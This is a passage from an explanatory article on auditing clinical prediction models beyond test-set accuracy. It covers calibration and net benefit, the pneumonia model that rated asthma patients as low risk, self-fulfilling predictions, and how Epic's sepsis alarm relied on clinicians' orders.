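# Auditing what clinical AI models have learned, beyond predictive accuracy

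## What clinical prediction models are tested on, and what an audit asks

A clinical prediction model takes data about a patient and returns a probability, for instance that the patient has a certain disease or will die before leaving hospital. The simplest are scores that a nurse can add up by hand, and the newest are neural networks with more than a hundred million parameters. Developers judge nearly all of them by setting some patients aside, running the model on them, and measuring how well its predictions match the recorded outcomes.

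A model can do well on that comparison and still have learned the wrong things. Hospital data reflect what clinicians suspected and how they treated patients, and this information also predicts outcomes. An audit is a planned examination of what a model has learned and relies on, and its results can change the decision to deploy the model.

### The record, and the models trained on it

Many of these models learn from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital record of a patient. Researchers often work with MIMIC-IV, a public, de-identified database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its current release covers roughly 365,000 people and 94,000 intensive care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on tools for querying it. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that the database holds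 each patient's age and sex, movements between wards, clinicians' orders, drugs prescribed and given, and laboratory results. It also holds bedside measurements and infusions for intensive care patients, and discharge summaries and radiology reports as free text. The database includes diagnosis codes too, which trained coders assign for billing after reading the signed notes, so a code records a conclusion about the whole stay and does not show when the patient fell ill.

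Hospitals do not collect this data for research, and each measurement exists because someone decided to take it. Johnson and colleagues plot data from one patient's intensive care stay after a cardiac arrest. The temperature readings are closely spaced at the start because staff were controlling the patient's temperature. An algorithm that counted only the number of readings would still learn something about how the patient was treated.

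A conventional risk model works from a fixed list of numbers. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, built a widely reused set of prediction tasks on MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. For their simplest model they took 17 physiological variables, cut each patient's time series into seven overlapping stretches and computed six statistics on each stretch, which makes 17 × 7 × 6 = 714 numbers. Logistic regression multiplies each number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the products to a constant $b$ and squeezes the sum into a probability:

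$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1x_1+\dots+w_{714}x_{714})}}$$

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. One of the six statistics is the number of measurements, so even this simple model receives direct information about how often staff checked on the patient.

An EHR foundation model is first trained without a particular outcome to predict. Its developers turn each record into a chronological sequence of codes and train a neural network to predict events in many patients' records. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models of about 120 million parameters each. Five learned by predicting either the next code or codes that the developers had hidden. The sixth, MOTOR, learned to predict the time until each of some 8,000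 codes appeared. After this stage, the network condenses a patient's history into 768 numbers. A logistic regression on those numbers, fitted to at most 100,000 labelled cases, then estimates the risk of death or any other labelled outcome. Developers can also fine-tune the whole network, which means continuing to train it on the labelled cases. The next event in a hospital record is often an order or a prescription, so a network that predicts records well has to predict clinicians' decisions as well as the course of disease.

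### Death, readmission and phenotype

Researchers mostly test these models on three tasks. For mortality, Harutyunyan and colleagues use data from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to predict whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. The patient died in hospital in 13.23% of their 21,139 stays. Jeanselme and colleagues also predict mortality at 48 hours, but for hospital stays in general, and they require at least two years of earlier history. For readmission, they predict at discharge whether the patient will return to hospital within 30 days for any reason, excluding same-day returns.

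In clinical prediction, phenotyping means deciding which conditions a patient has. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose 25, from septicaemia to high blood pressure, and took the labels from billing codes. Because the codes have no timestamps, they gave the model data from the entire stay, as they acknowledge. Such a model classifies completed stays, so it could not warn anyone during the stay. Jeanselme and colleagues replaced the 25 conditions with 11, each with a clinically validated definition, rules about timing, and a group restricted to patients already at risk. *LLM4EHR* (2026) still applies the original 25 conditions, and a mortality label for stays of at least 48 hours, to MIMIC-IV.

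Death is the only one of these outcomes that is simply a fact about the patient. A readmission also depends on someone's decision to admit, and a phenotype label depends on what a clinician wrote and how a coder interpreted it.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

The usual score on all these tasks is the AUROC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who had the outcome than for a random patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

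| Outcome | Predicted risk | Risk after halving |
|---|---|---|
| died | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| survived | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| died | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| survived | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| survived | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Two deaths and three survivors make six pairs of one death and one survivor. Of the patients who died, the one scored 0.9 ranks above all three survivors, and the one scored 0.4 ranks above two but below the survivor scored 0.5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

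Halving every risk leaves the order alone, and the AUROC is still 0.83. What it ruins is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: in a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. The original risks add up to 2.2 expected deaths, close to the 2 that occurred, and the halved ones to 1.1. (Five patients prove nothing about calibration, but the direction is clear.)

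Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, discuss two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a marginally higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the customary treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2. Choosing between the models by AUROC would therefore have nearly doubled the number of men selected for treatment.

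Once there is a threshold, sensitivity and positive predictive value also matter. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. In the table, an alarm set at 0.35 flags three patients, including both who died, so its sensitivity is 2/2 and its positive predictive value is 2/3. With the halved risks, the same alarm flags one patient and misses one of the two deaths.

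Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of them with cancer, a 10% threshold flagged 578, of whom 414 had cancer, giving a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 72%. If the sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same in a population where only 2% had cancer, about 5% of the women flagged would have it.

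The AUROC of ADNEX in this group was 0.91, which sounds decisive. Van Calster and colleagues insist that no AUROC value qualifies a model as useful, because ranking takes no account of what mistakes cost. They recommend adding a measure such as net benefit, which for a threshold $t$ and $N$ patients is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

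A threshold of 10% means accepting nine unnecessary extensive operations for one that removes a cancer, so each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. With this weighting, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman the extensive operation. Nearly half the women in this group had cancer, and at this threshold the model's excellent ranking added very little benefit.

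### Clinical competence

A clinically competent model gives outputs that stay correct and useful for the decision at hand, for the right medical reasons, even in patients and settings unlike the training data. A test-set AUROC supports the much narrower claim that the model tended to assign higher risk to the test patients who died than to those who lived, under the care their clinicians chose to give. Those outcomes depended on both disease and treatment, but a clinician who consults the model still has to decide on treatment.

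The score also measures performance at only one hospital. Harutyunyan and colleagues set aside 15% of their patients for testing, but those patients came from the same hospital as the rest. A model that learned quirks of that hospital's record-keeping in training can use them just as well in the test. External validation, which tests a model on patients from a place or period not used in development, catches some of these quirks but not biases that most hospitals share.

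Some faults can raise a model's test score while making it worse in clinical use. Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs include information that exists only because the outcome has happened or someone has already recognised it, such as a palliative care referral in the input of a mortality model. Treatment confounding occurs when clinicians treat patients with a condition differently, which distorts the link between that condition and an outcome. A shortcut is a cue, such as a bed number, that predicts the outcome in the data at hand but has no stable medical connection with it.

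Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed, in an analysis of self-fulfilling prophecies, that after deployment a model can rank patients well by risk or be well calibrated and still harm them. Suppose a model predicts that a certain group of patients will die despite intensive treatment, and clinicians therefore withhold it. The patients die and the prediction looks accurate. But if treatment would have saved some of them, the prediction contributed to their deaths.

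There is a reasonable argument for not worrying about how a model reaches its predictions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody can fully explain how lithium steadies mood or how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Doctors use them because patients do better with them. By that standard, a model that improves outcomes is worth using, and requiring it to predict for the right reasons would hold software to a stricter standard than many good drugs have met.

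The argument is sound, but it supports relying on outcome evidence. A test-set AUROC is not outcome evidence, because no clinician treated anyone in the test set on the model's advice. The equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients whose clinicians see the model's output with patients whose clinicians do not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues likewise want evaluation to focus on treatment decisions and patient outcomes. A model that had passed such a trial would need much less auditing, though probably still some, because its inputs vary with local habit, whereas a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital. Jeanselme and colleagues counted an average of 118.4 distinct recorded events a year at Columbia's medical centre and 28.6 at Stanford. Knowing what a model relies on helps to judge whether a good result in one hospital will carry over to another, and an audit can provide that knowledge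 before any patient is exposed to the model.

### Finding out what a model relies on

*Machine Learning for Health* (Oala, Murchison and colleagues, 2021), an editorial that draws on work by the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization, describes an audit as having technical, clinical and regulatory parts. One reason it gives for auditing is that a model can learn rules of thumb that differ from those people would expect a human to use. The methods for uncovering such rules differ mainly in how much of the model's internal workings they examine.

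A behavioural test changes a model's inputs and observes its outputs. An auditor alters one entry in a patient's record, runs the model on both versions and compares the predicted risks. It is reassuring if the predicted risk of death rises as blood pressure worsens but does not change with the bed number. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so a hospital can run it on a product bought from a vendor. However, it reveals only the effects of entries the auditor thought to vary, and a careless edit can create a patient who could not exist, for whom the output means little.

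Probes are used to test what information is in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. The auditor runs thousands of patients' data through the network, saves the activations at one layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict something from them, such as whether each patient was on dialysis. If the classifier succeeds on new patients, the activations encode dialysis. Developers use the same technique to adapt a foundation model to a new task.

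Encoding is not use, however. Imagine a network with two internal numbers, $h_1$ for severity of illness and $h_2$ for the ward, whose output is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2h_1 + 0\cdot h_2)}}$$

A probe recovers the ward perfectly from $h_2$, but the ward doesn't affect any prediction. To detect this, the auditor has to intervene in the computation. Ablation removes a feature or component, typically by setting it to zero or to its average over many patients, and lets the rest of the network run as before. Information counts as used if removing it changes the output, and here setting $h_2$ to zero doesn't change any prediction.

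A probe that finds kidney failure or a patient's insurance status in a model's activations does not show that the model's prediction depends on either. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, which argues for audits beyond predictive accuracy, treats encoding and use as separate questions. Its evidence of encoding is that internal features correspond to diagnosis codes held out for that test. For use, it alters activations and measures the effects later in the network. This comes closer to testing use but does not show that the prediction changes.

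Ablation can mislead too. If a network stores the ward in two places and can use either copy, removing one doesn't change the output, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the ward does not matter. Setting a component to zero may also put the network in a state that no real patient produces, and a large change in the output then reflects damage to the network more than reliance on that component. Even when an ablation shows that a model uses some information, a clinician still has to judge whether that information is a good medical reason for the prediction.

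## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the 1990s, American researchers had to make such a judgement about asthma. They wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of building a model to do this. The data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables, including age, other diseases, blood tests and X-ray findings.

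The researchers trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those patients had died. When a model selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) later reanalysed the same patients in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They report an AUROC of 0.843 for logistic regression and roughly 0.86 for the neural networks. On another of the project's datasets the gap was much wider, with 0.86 for the networks and 0.77 for logistic regression. The networks were the project's most accurate models, but its members decided not to use them on patients.

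The reason came from a less accurate method, a program that learned if-then rules. On one of the datasets, it produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. This is medically backwards, but the pattern in the data was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below average.

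None of the 46 variables records intensive care, so they cannot confirm the explanation. It is also possible that people with asthma seek help sooner, or that doctors admit them with milder pneumonia than other patients. Because the data include only inpatients, admitting milder cases would by itself lower the death rate among patients with asthma. In each of these explanations, the low risk comes from how patients and doctors respond to asthma, rather than from any protective effect of asthma itself.

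The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, which is likely, because logistic regression had learned it too. They could correct the logistic regression by changing the weight on asthma, and could have corrected the networks by, for instance, retraining them without the asthma variable. But they worried that the networks might contain other such patterns that nobody could see. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network would then recommend sending them home. The team used logistic regression and accepted the lower AUROC.

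Because there were only 46 inputs, an auditor could also have run a behavioural test on each one. This would have directly exposed the asthma effect in a network, though it could miss effects that arise only from combinations of inputs.

### Reading and editing a risk curve

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a type of model that is both accurate and readable. A generalised additive model (GAM) computes a patient's risk $p$ from

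$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{46}(x_{46})$$

The left side is the log odds of death, $\beta_0$ sets the baseline, and each $f_j$ is a curve fitted to one variable during training. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Because each curve depends on a single variable, a clinician can plot the curves and read the model one graph at a time. Caruana and colleagues favour a version that also includes terms for selected pairs of variables, which they draw as heat maps. It uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs and has 56 terms in total. Its AUROC of 0.857 roughly matched that of the 1990s neural networks, and without the pairs the AUROC was 0.854.

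The height of a curve at the patient's value on the horizontal axis is the number of points added to the log odds of death. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table starts from a baseline risk of 10% (log odds of −2.2) and assumes that all the patient's other terms are zero.

| Value in the record | Points added | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| age under 50 | −0.27 | 7.8% |
| age 70 | 0 | 10% |
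| age 86 | +0.35 | 13.6% |
| temperature above 41.5 °C | +1 or more | 23% or more |

Asthma is a yes-or-no variable, and the score for "yes" on its graph is below zero. A clinician who sees this can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk. Each graph's scores average zero over the training patients, so deleting one graph does not change the average total score.

Choosing the new height is harder, because these data contain no information about asthma patients who stayed at home. Setting it to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, although Caruana and colleagues believe that asthma patients outside hospital are at much higher risk. Retraining without the asthma variable may not fully remove its effect, because other variables that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing, could take over part of it.

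The graphs also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve had a strange shape because the database had coded heart rate as zero for 91% of patients and contained no values between 40 and 120, the range that covers nearly everyone who is not seriously ill.

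Cooper and colleagues had already noted that a zero can mean either a normal result or a missing one. The model's curve for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can reveal kidney damage, shows a lower risk for patients with a zero. Caruana and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy, but the zeros could equally be normal results.

### Right under existing care, wrong as advice

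The asthma case is the standard example of treatment confounding. Let $q$ be the share of asthma patients who receive intensive care, and let $d$ stand for the death rate with each kind of care. A model trained on hospital records estimates

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma}) = q\,d_{\text{intensive}} + (1-q)\,d_{\text{other}}$$

If nearly all asthma patients go to intensive care, $q$ is close to 1 and the model in effect predicts the death rate in intensive care. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs the death rate at home, which more records of the same kind will not provide. Even if a few asthma patients did go home, doctors presumably chose the mildest cases, so the death rate among them would understate the risk of sending the others home.

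Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. This assumption fails for patients who do well because of hospital treatment.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom have asthma. The asthma patients all go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, but 20% would die if untreated. Of the other patients, 10% die. A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma correctly learns that the risk under existing care is 5% for asthma patients and 10% for the others. The hospital then starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 7%.

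| Patients | Predicted risk | Deaths under existing care | Deaths on the model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 5% | 5 | 20 |
| 900 without asthma | 10% | 90 | 90 |

Before the change, the model is perfectly calibrated and right to rank asthma patients lower. Acting on its advice raises their deaths fourfold.

The model's AUROC on the old records is only 0.53 because it uses a single variable. Suppose a clinician corrects the model so that it gives asthma patients their true untreated risk of 20%. The corrected model's AUROC on the same records is 0.47, so choosing by test score would mean choosing the original, dangerous model. Testing both at another hospital would lead to the same choice if that hospital also sent its asthma patients to intensive care.

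An ideal dataset would come from a trial that randomly assigned pneumonia patients to home or hospital care. Cooper and colleagues ruled this out as unethical because some severely ill people would be treated at home. They planned instead to use records of inpatients and outpatients, and to predict outcomes separately for each place of treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues likewise recommend models that predict what would happen under a specified treatment. Such models need either large, good randomised trials or records that contain everything that influenced both treatment choice and outcome, and hospital records rarely do.

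### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

In the invented asthma example, a hospital that monitored its model might notice the harm, because after the change 20% of asthma patients die instead of the predicted 5%, and the AUROC falls from 0.53 to 0.45. The self-fulfilling predictions that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe are harder to catch, because the AUROC stays the same or rises while patients get worse care.

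In their example, a hospital wants to reduce overtreatment of people with end-stage cancer, so it reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours get worse predictions. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help.

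Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. While everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUROC is 0.60. Once the hospital follows the model, 20 more patients die and the AUROC rises to 0.71, because the patients with poor predictions now do worse and the model separates the two groups more sharply.

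The formal result covers a deliberately simple setting. There is one treatment, which a patient either gets or doesn't, one outcome that either happens or doesn't, and one feature $X$ that divides patients into two groups. Before the model arrives, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the group whose predicted probability lies above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Write $Y_1$ for a patient's outcome with treatment and $Y_0$ for the outcome without it, where 1 means survival. Suppose that in both groups some patients survive and some die, before and after deployment, and that treatment never lowers the chance of survival:

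$$P(Y_1=1\mid X=x)\;\ge\;P(Y_0=1\mid X=x)\quad\text{for both groups}$$

Then the AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before. If doctors previously treated everyone, and treatment helped the group that no longer gets it, deployment has also harmed that group. The proof holds however well the model performed on historical data, so good external validation does not rule out this harm.

Real care is rarely this uniform. Doctors were already treating asthma patients differently, for example, so the theorem doesn't cover the pneumonia case. The radiotherapy hospital is hypothetical, and the supporting evidence comes from simulations. In some of them, the AUROC rose by more than 0.1 while patients came to harm, even though the treatment was beneficial on average and its effects were not extreme. The simulations show that the problem can occur under ordinary conditions, but not how often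 it does.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. In this scenario, stem-cell transplant patients have a predicted survival below 10% and stop receiving ECMO. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, the hospital will not find out.

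Monitoring a model's calibration does not show whether the model is helping or harming patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no treatment decision that mattered. A loss of calibration could mean harm or benefit. For example, if a model accurately predicts heart attacks and doctors then prevent half of them, its predictions will be too high even though patients benefited.

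They want a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which clinicians see the model's output. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is weaker, because other things at the hospital may also have changed. Cooper and colleagues had suggested much the same trial in 1997. Their pneumonia model would pass if patients did at least as well with it and more of them stayed at home.

### The case for using only readable models

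The pneumonia researchers rejected their neural networks because nobody could understand how they made predictions. Rudin (2018) generalizes this choice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that for decisions with serious consequences, developers should build models that people can understand from the start, instead of building a black box and explaining it afterwards.

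Rudin argues in part that when data are structured and the variables are meaningful, simple, readable models frequently perform as well as complex ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models and correcting the data brought significant improvements. The pneumonia results support her argument, since a readable model matched the neural networks and its odd heart rate curve exposed a problem in the data.

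She also distrusts explanations, which are usually second, simpler models that imitate the black box. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which those are. An imitation may also reach the same outputs from different variables. For example, an imitation of the pneumonia network might rely on wheezing where the network relies on asthma, and a clinician who trusted it would fix the wrong thing. This objection applies less to behavioural tests and ablation, which examine the model itself.

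Rudin allows that some field might require a complete black box, though she had not come across one in her own work, including in healthcare. Complex hospital records are an obvious candidate. Experts selected the 46 pneumonia variables by hand, whereas an EHR foundation model processes thousands of kinds of events in sequence, and an X-ray has no meaningful variables until someone defines them. Any loss of accuracy would also mean more missed patients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005), a later study from the same project, stresses the practical importance of finding ever better predictive methods.

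Having many variables does not by itself seem to make a readable model less accurate than an unreadable one. Caruana and colleagues also predicted 30-day readmission with 3,956 variables per patient, training on 195,901 patients. Their readable model had an AUROC of 0.783, within 0.001 of boosted trees, a strong but unreadable method. However, those variables were already condensed from the records, and the comparison included no network that processes the events in order. The pneumonia and readmission results therefore don't show whether a readable model can match such a network.

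The readmission model has 4,456 terms, so its readability is also doubtful. Caruana and colleagues discussed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. A clinician can check any one of the curves, but a hospital seems unlikely to review thousands of them before using the model.

A readable rule helps only if someone recognises it as wrong. The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicts what doctors know. The 1990s team had readable models too, but did not recognise the similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease. It is also easy to find a reason for almost any curve. The risk of death jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in health insurance may explain the first jump, and that at 86 doctors may treat patients differently or the model may be wrong. They present these as guesses that need checking. A hurried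 reviewer might accept the first plausible explanation, or delete a real effect because it looks odd.

Rudin's rule still seems right for a problem like pneumonia triage, which has a few dozen meaningful variables, because the readable model lost no accuracy and was easy to repair. With thousands of variables, a hospital would need another way to find the patterns worth questioning.

### Showing the clinician comparable patients

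One possibility is to show clinicians the past cases behind a prediction. A simple method of this kind in the 1997 study found the 400 patients in the training data most similar to each new patient and used the share who had died as the predicted risk. It was somewhat less accurate than the neural network. When each method picked 30% of patients as likely survivors, over repeated random splits of the data, 1.5% of those picked by similarity had died, compared with 0.9% of those picked by the network.

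*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026) proposes combining this idea with a foundation model. The model would return a group of comparable past patients and their outcomes instead of a risk score alone. During training, it would learn to place patients from the same clinically defined group close together in its internal representation, and to keep apart patients who look similar but belong to different groups. Developers could add this to an existing model without rebuilding it. The proposal builds on earlier systems such as CohortNet, which learns its patient groups as part of the model, and NeuralCohort, whose representations of patient groups carry over between prediction tasks.

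Clinicians could count the patients in such a group, remove those who don't belong, and divide the rest by treatment. For example, a doctor might look up a pneumonia patient with asthma and see 100 similar patients, 5 of whom died. Dividing them by treatment might show that 97 went to intensive care. The low death rate would then no longer look like a reason to send the patient home, and the doctor would see that the hospital has almost no experience of what happens when such patients go home.

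This works only if the system records and displays the treatment. It also depends on how the model measures similarity between patients, since the best comparison group for kidney injury may be the wrong one for heart failure in the same patient. If the network computes its risk score separately from the group it displays, the group becomes another after-the-fact explanation, with the weaknesses that Rudin describes. The design is still a proposal, and Zheng lists five hypotheses that could refute it. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether a busy doctor who sees 5 deaths in 100 checks what care those 100 patients received.

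## A hospital sepsis alarm that followed the clinicians

Doctors' decisions affected the outcomes that the pneumonia models learned to predict, and in a sepsis model they can also be among the inputs. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's extreme reaction to an infection. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they start, but the first signs are vague and clinicians miss cases, so a program that detected sepsis before the staff did could save lives.

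In 2018, Epic Systems released a sepsis alarm that runs inside its record software, which more than half of US hospitals use. The alarm, called the Epic Sepsis Model, soon reached hundreds of hospitals. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 about every 20 minutes. The model is a penalised logistic regression, meaning that training discourages large weights, which makes it less likely to fit chance patterns. Epic trained it on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

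Training also required a label for who had sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, described how Epic defined this label in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs. Training therefore favoured inputs that predicted that clinicians would recognise sepsis, and an antibiotic order is strong evidence that they already have.

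### The first independent test

Singh and his colleagues tested the model on 27,697 patients at Michigan's academic hospital, who had 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), reports an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83.

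The hospital had set the alarm to go off at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. At that threshold the model raised an alarm in 18% of all hospitalisations, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Reassessing patients at every alarm to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours would have taken 109 assessments per case.

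The researchers also checked which septic patients received antibiotics on time, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Rearranging their counts gives this comparison:

| Sepsis cases | Number | Flagged by the model | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| antibiotics on time | about 1,685 | 660 | 39% |
| antibiotics late or never | about 867 | 183 | 21% |

The model was nearly twice as likely to flag patients whom doctors treated promptly as patients they did not, so it was least likely to flag the patients who most needed an alarm. This does not show that the model was copying the doctors, because obvious cases are easier for both doctors and models to recognize.

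Epic replied that the analysis left out the tuning that should come before real use. It also said that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases, and its AUROC would have stayed the same. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that its customers' administrators can see the full formula and the inputs.

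Much of the disagreement is about what counts as sepsis. Singh said that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis, but that billing practice varies between hospitals and departments and is a poor guide to who had sepsis. His team used either CDC surveillance criteria or diagnosis codes together with measured signs of inflammation and organ damage. Although the definition relied partly on codes, it required physical evidence that the patient was ill at a particular time. An alarm needs that time, which Epic had taken from the clinicians' actions.

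### Cutting off the record before treatment

Most evaluations count an alarm as a success if it sounds before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, even if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic model's performance came from such alarms. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis.

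For each septic patient, the researchers looked up when the record first met the sepsis criteria and when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. A blood culture looks for microbes in the blood, and a raised lactate level can mean that tissues are short of oxygen. They took the first of these orders as a sign that a clinician had recognised possible sepsis. In 84.8% of the septic hospitalisations, an order came before the patient met the criteria.

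They then scored the model three times with different cut-offs. If $s_i(t)$ is the model's score for hospitalisation $i$ at time $t$, the score that counts for a cut-off $\tau_i$ is the highest one before it:

$$S_i = \max_{t<\tau_i} s_i(t)$$

Taking the highest score imitates an alarm, which sounds the first time a patient reaches the threshold. An invented patient shows how much the cut-off matters:

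| Time | Event | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | admission | 3 |
| 9:40 | no change | 4 |
| 10:00 | doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics | 4 |
| 10:20 | the orders are now in the record | 7 |
| 11:00 | patient meets the sepsis criteria | 9 |
| 15:00 | patient is in intensive care | 25 |

This patient's score is 25 over the whole stay and 7 with a cut-off at 11:00, so at a threshold of 6 the model is credited with detecting sepsis either way. With a cut-off at 10:00, the score is 4 and the model misses the case. The alarm at 10:20 would have prompted the doctor to consider sepsis 20 minutes after she had acted on it.

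Across all the hospitalisations, Kamran and colleagues found the following:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| all, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 has no clinical value, because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The 0.62 is close to the result of the 2021 study. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so picking patients at random would have worked about as well.

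The researchers repeated the test with each kind of order separately. Counting only predictions made before the first blood culture order cut the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, the largest drop for any single order. Counting only those made before the first order for fluids lowered it only to 0.61. This small drop is unsurprising, since fewer than 30% of septic patients had an order for fluids, and it typically came a few minutes after the patient had met the criteria.

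Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect a serious infection, so the order reveals their suspicion hours or days before the laboratory has a result. A quarter of antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before the patient met the criteria, while the corresponding figure for blood cultures was just under 5 hours. Cutting off the record at the antibiotic order therefore often removed more of it but hurt the model less, which supports this reading. Patients receive antibiotics for many reasons, such as preventing infection after surgery, so an antibiotic order is a less specific sign of suspected sepsis.

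### Less data or less suspicion

An earlier cut-off also gives the model less information. Septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. They also tend to get sicker in between, so even a model that didn't rely on clinicians' actions at all would probably do worse at the earlier time.

Kamran and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. In one, they divided the septic patients into five groups by how many orders the record held when treatment began, and compared each group with all the patients without sepsis. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on those made before the criteria were met, but the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose. Lack of data therefore seems to explain part of the drop. But the analysis can't fully separate the two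 explanations, because within each group the later predictions still used more data than the earlier ones.

For the other, more informative check, the researchers built a simple baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders.

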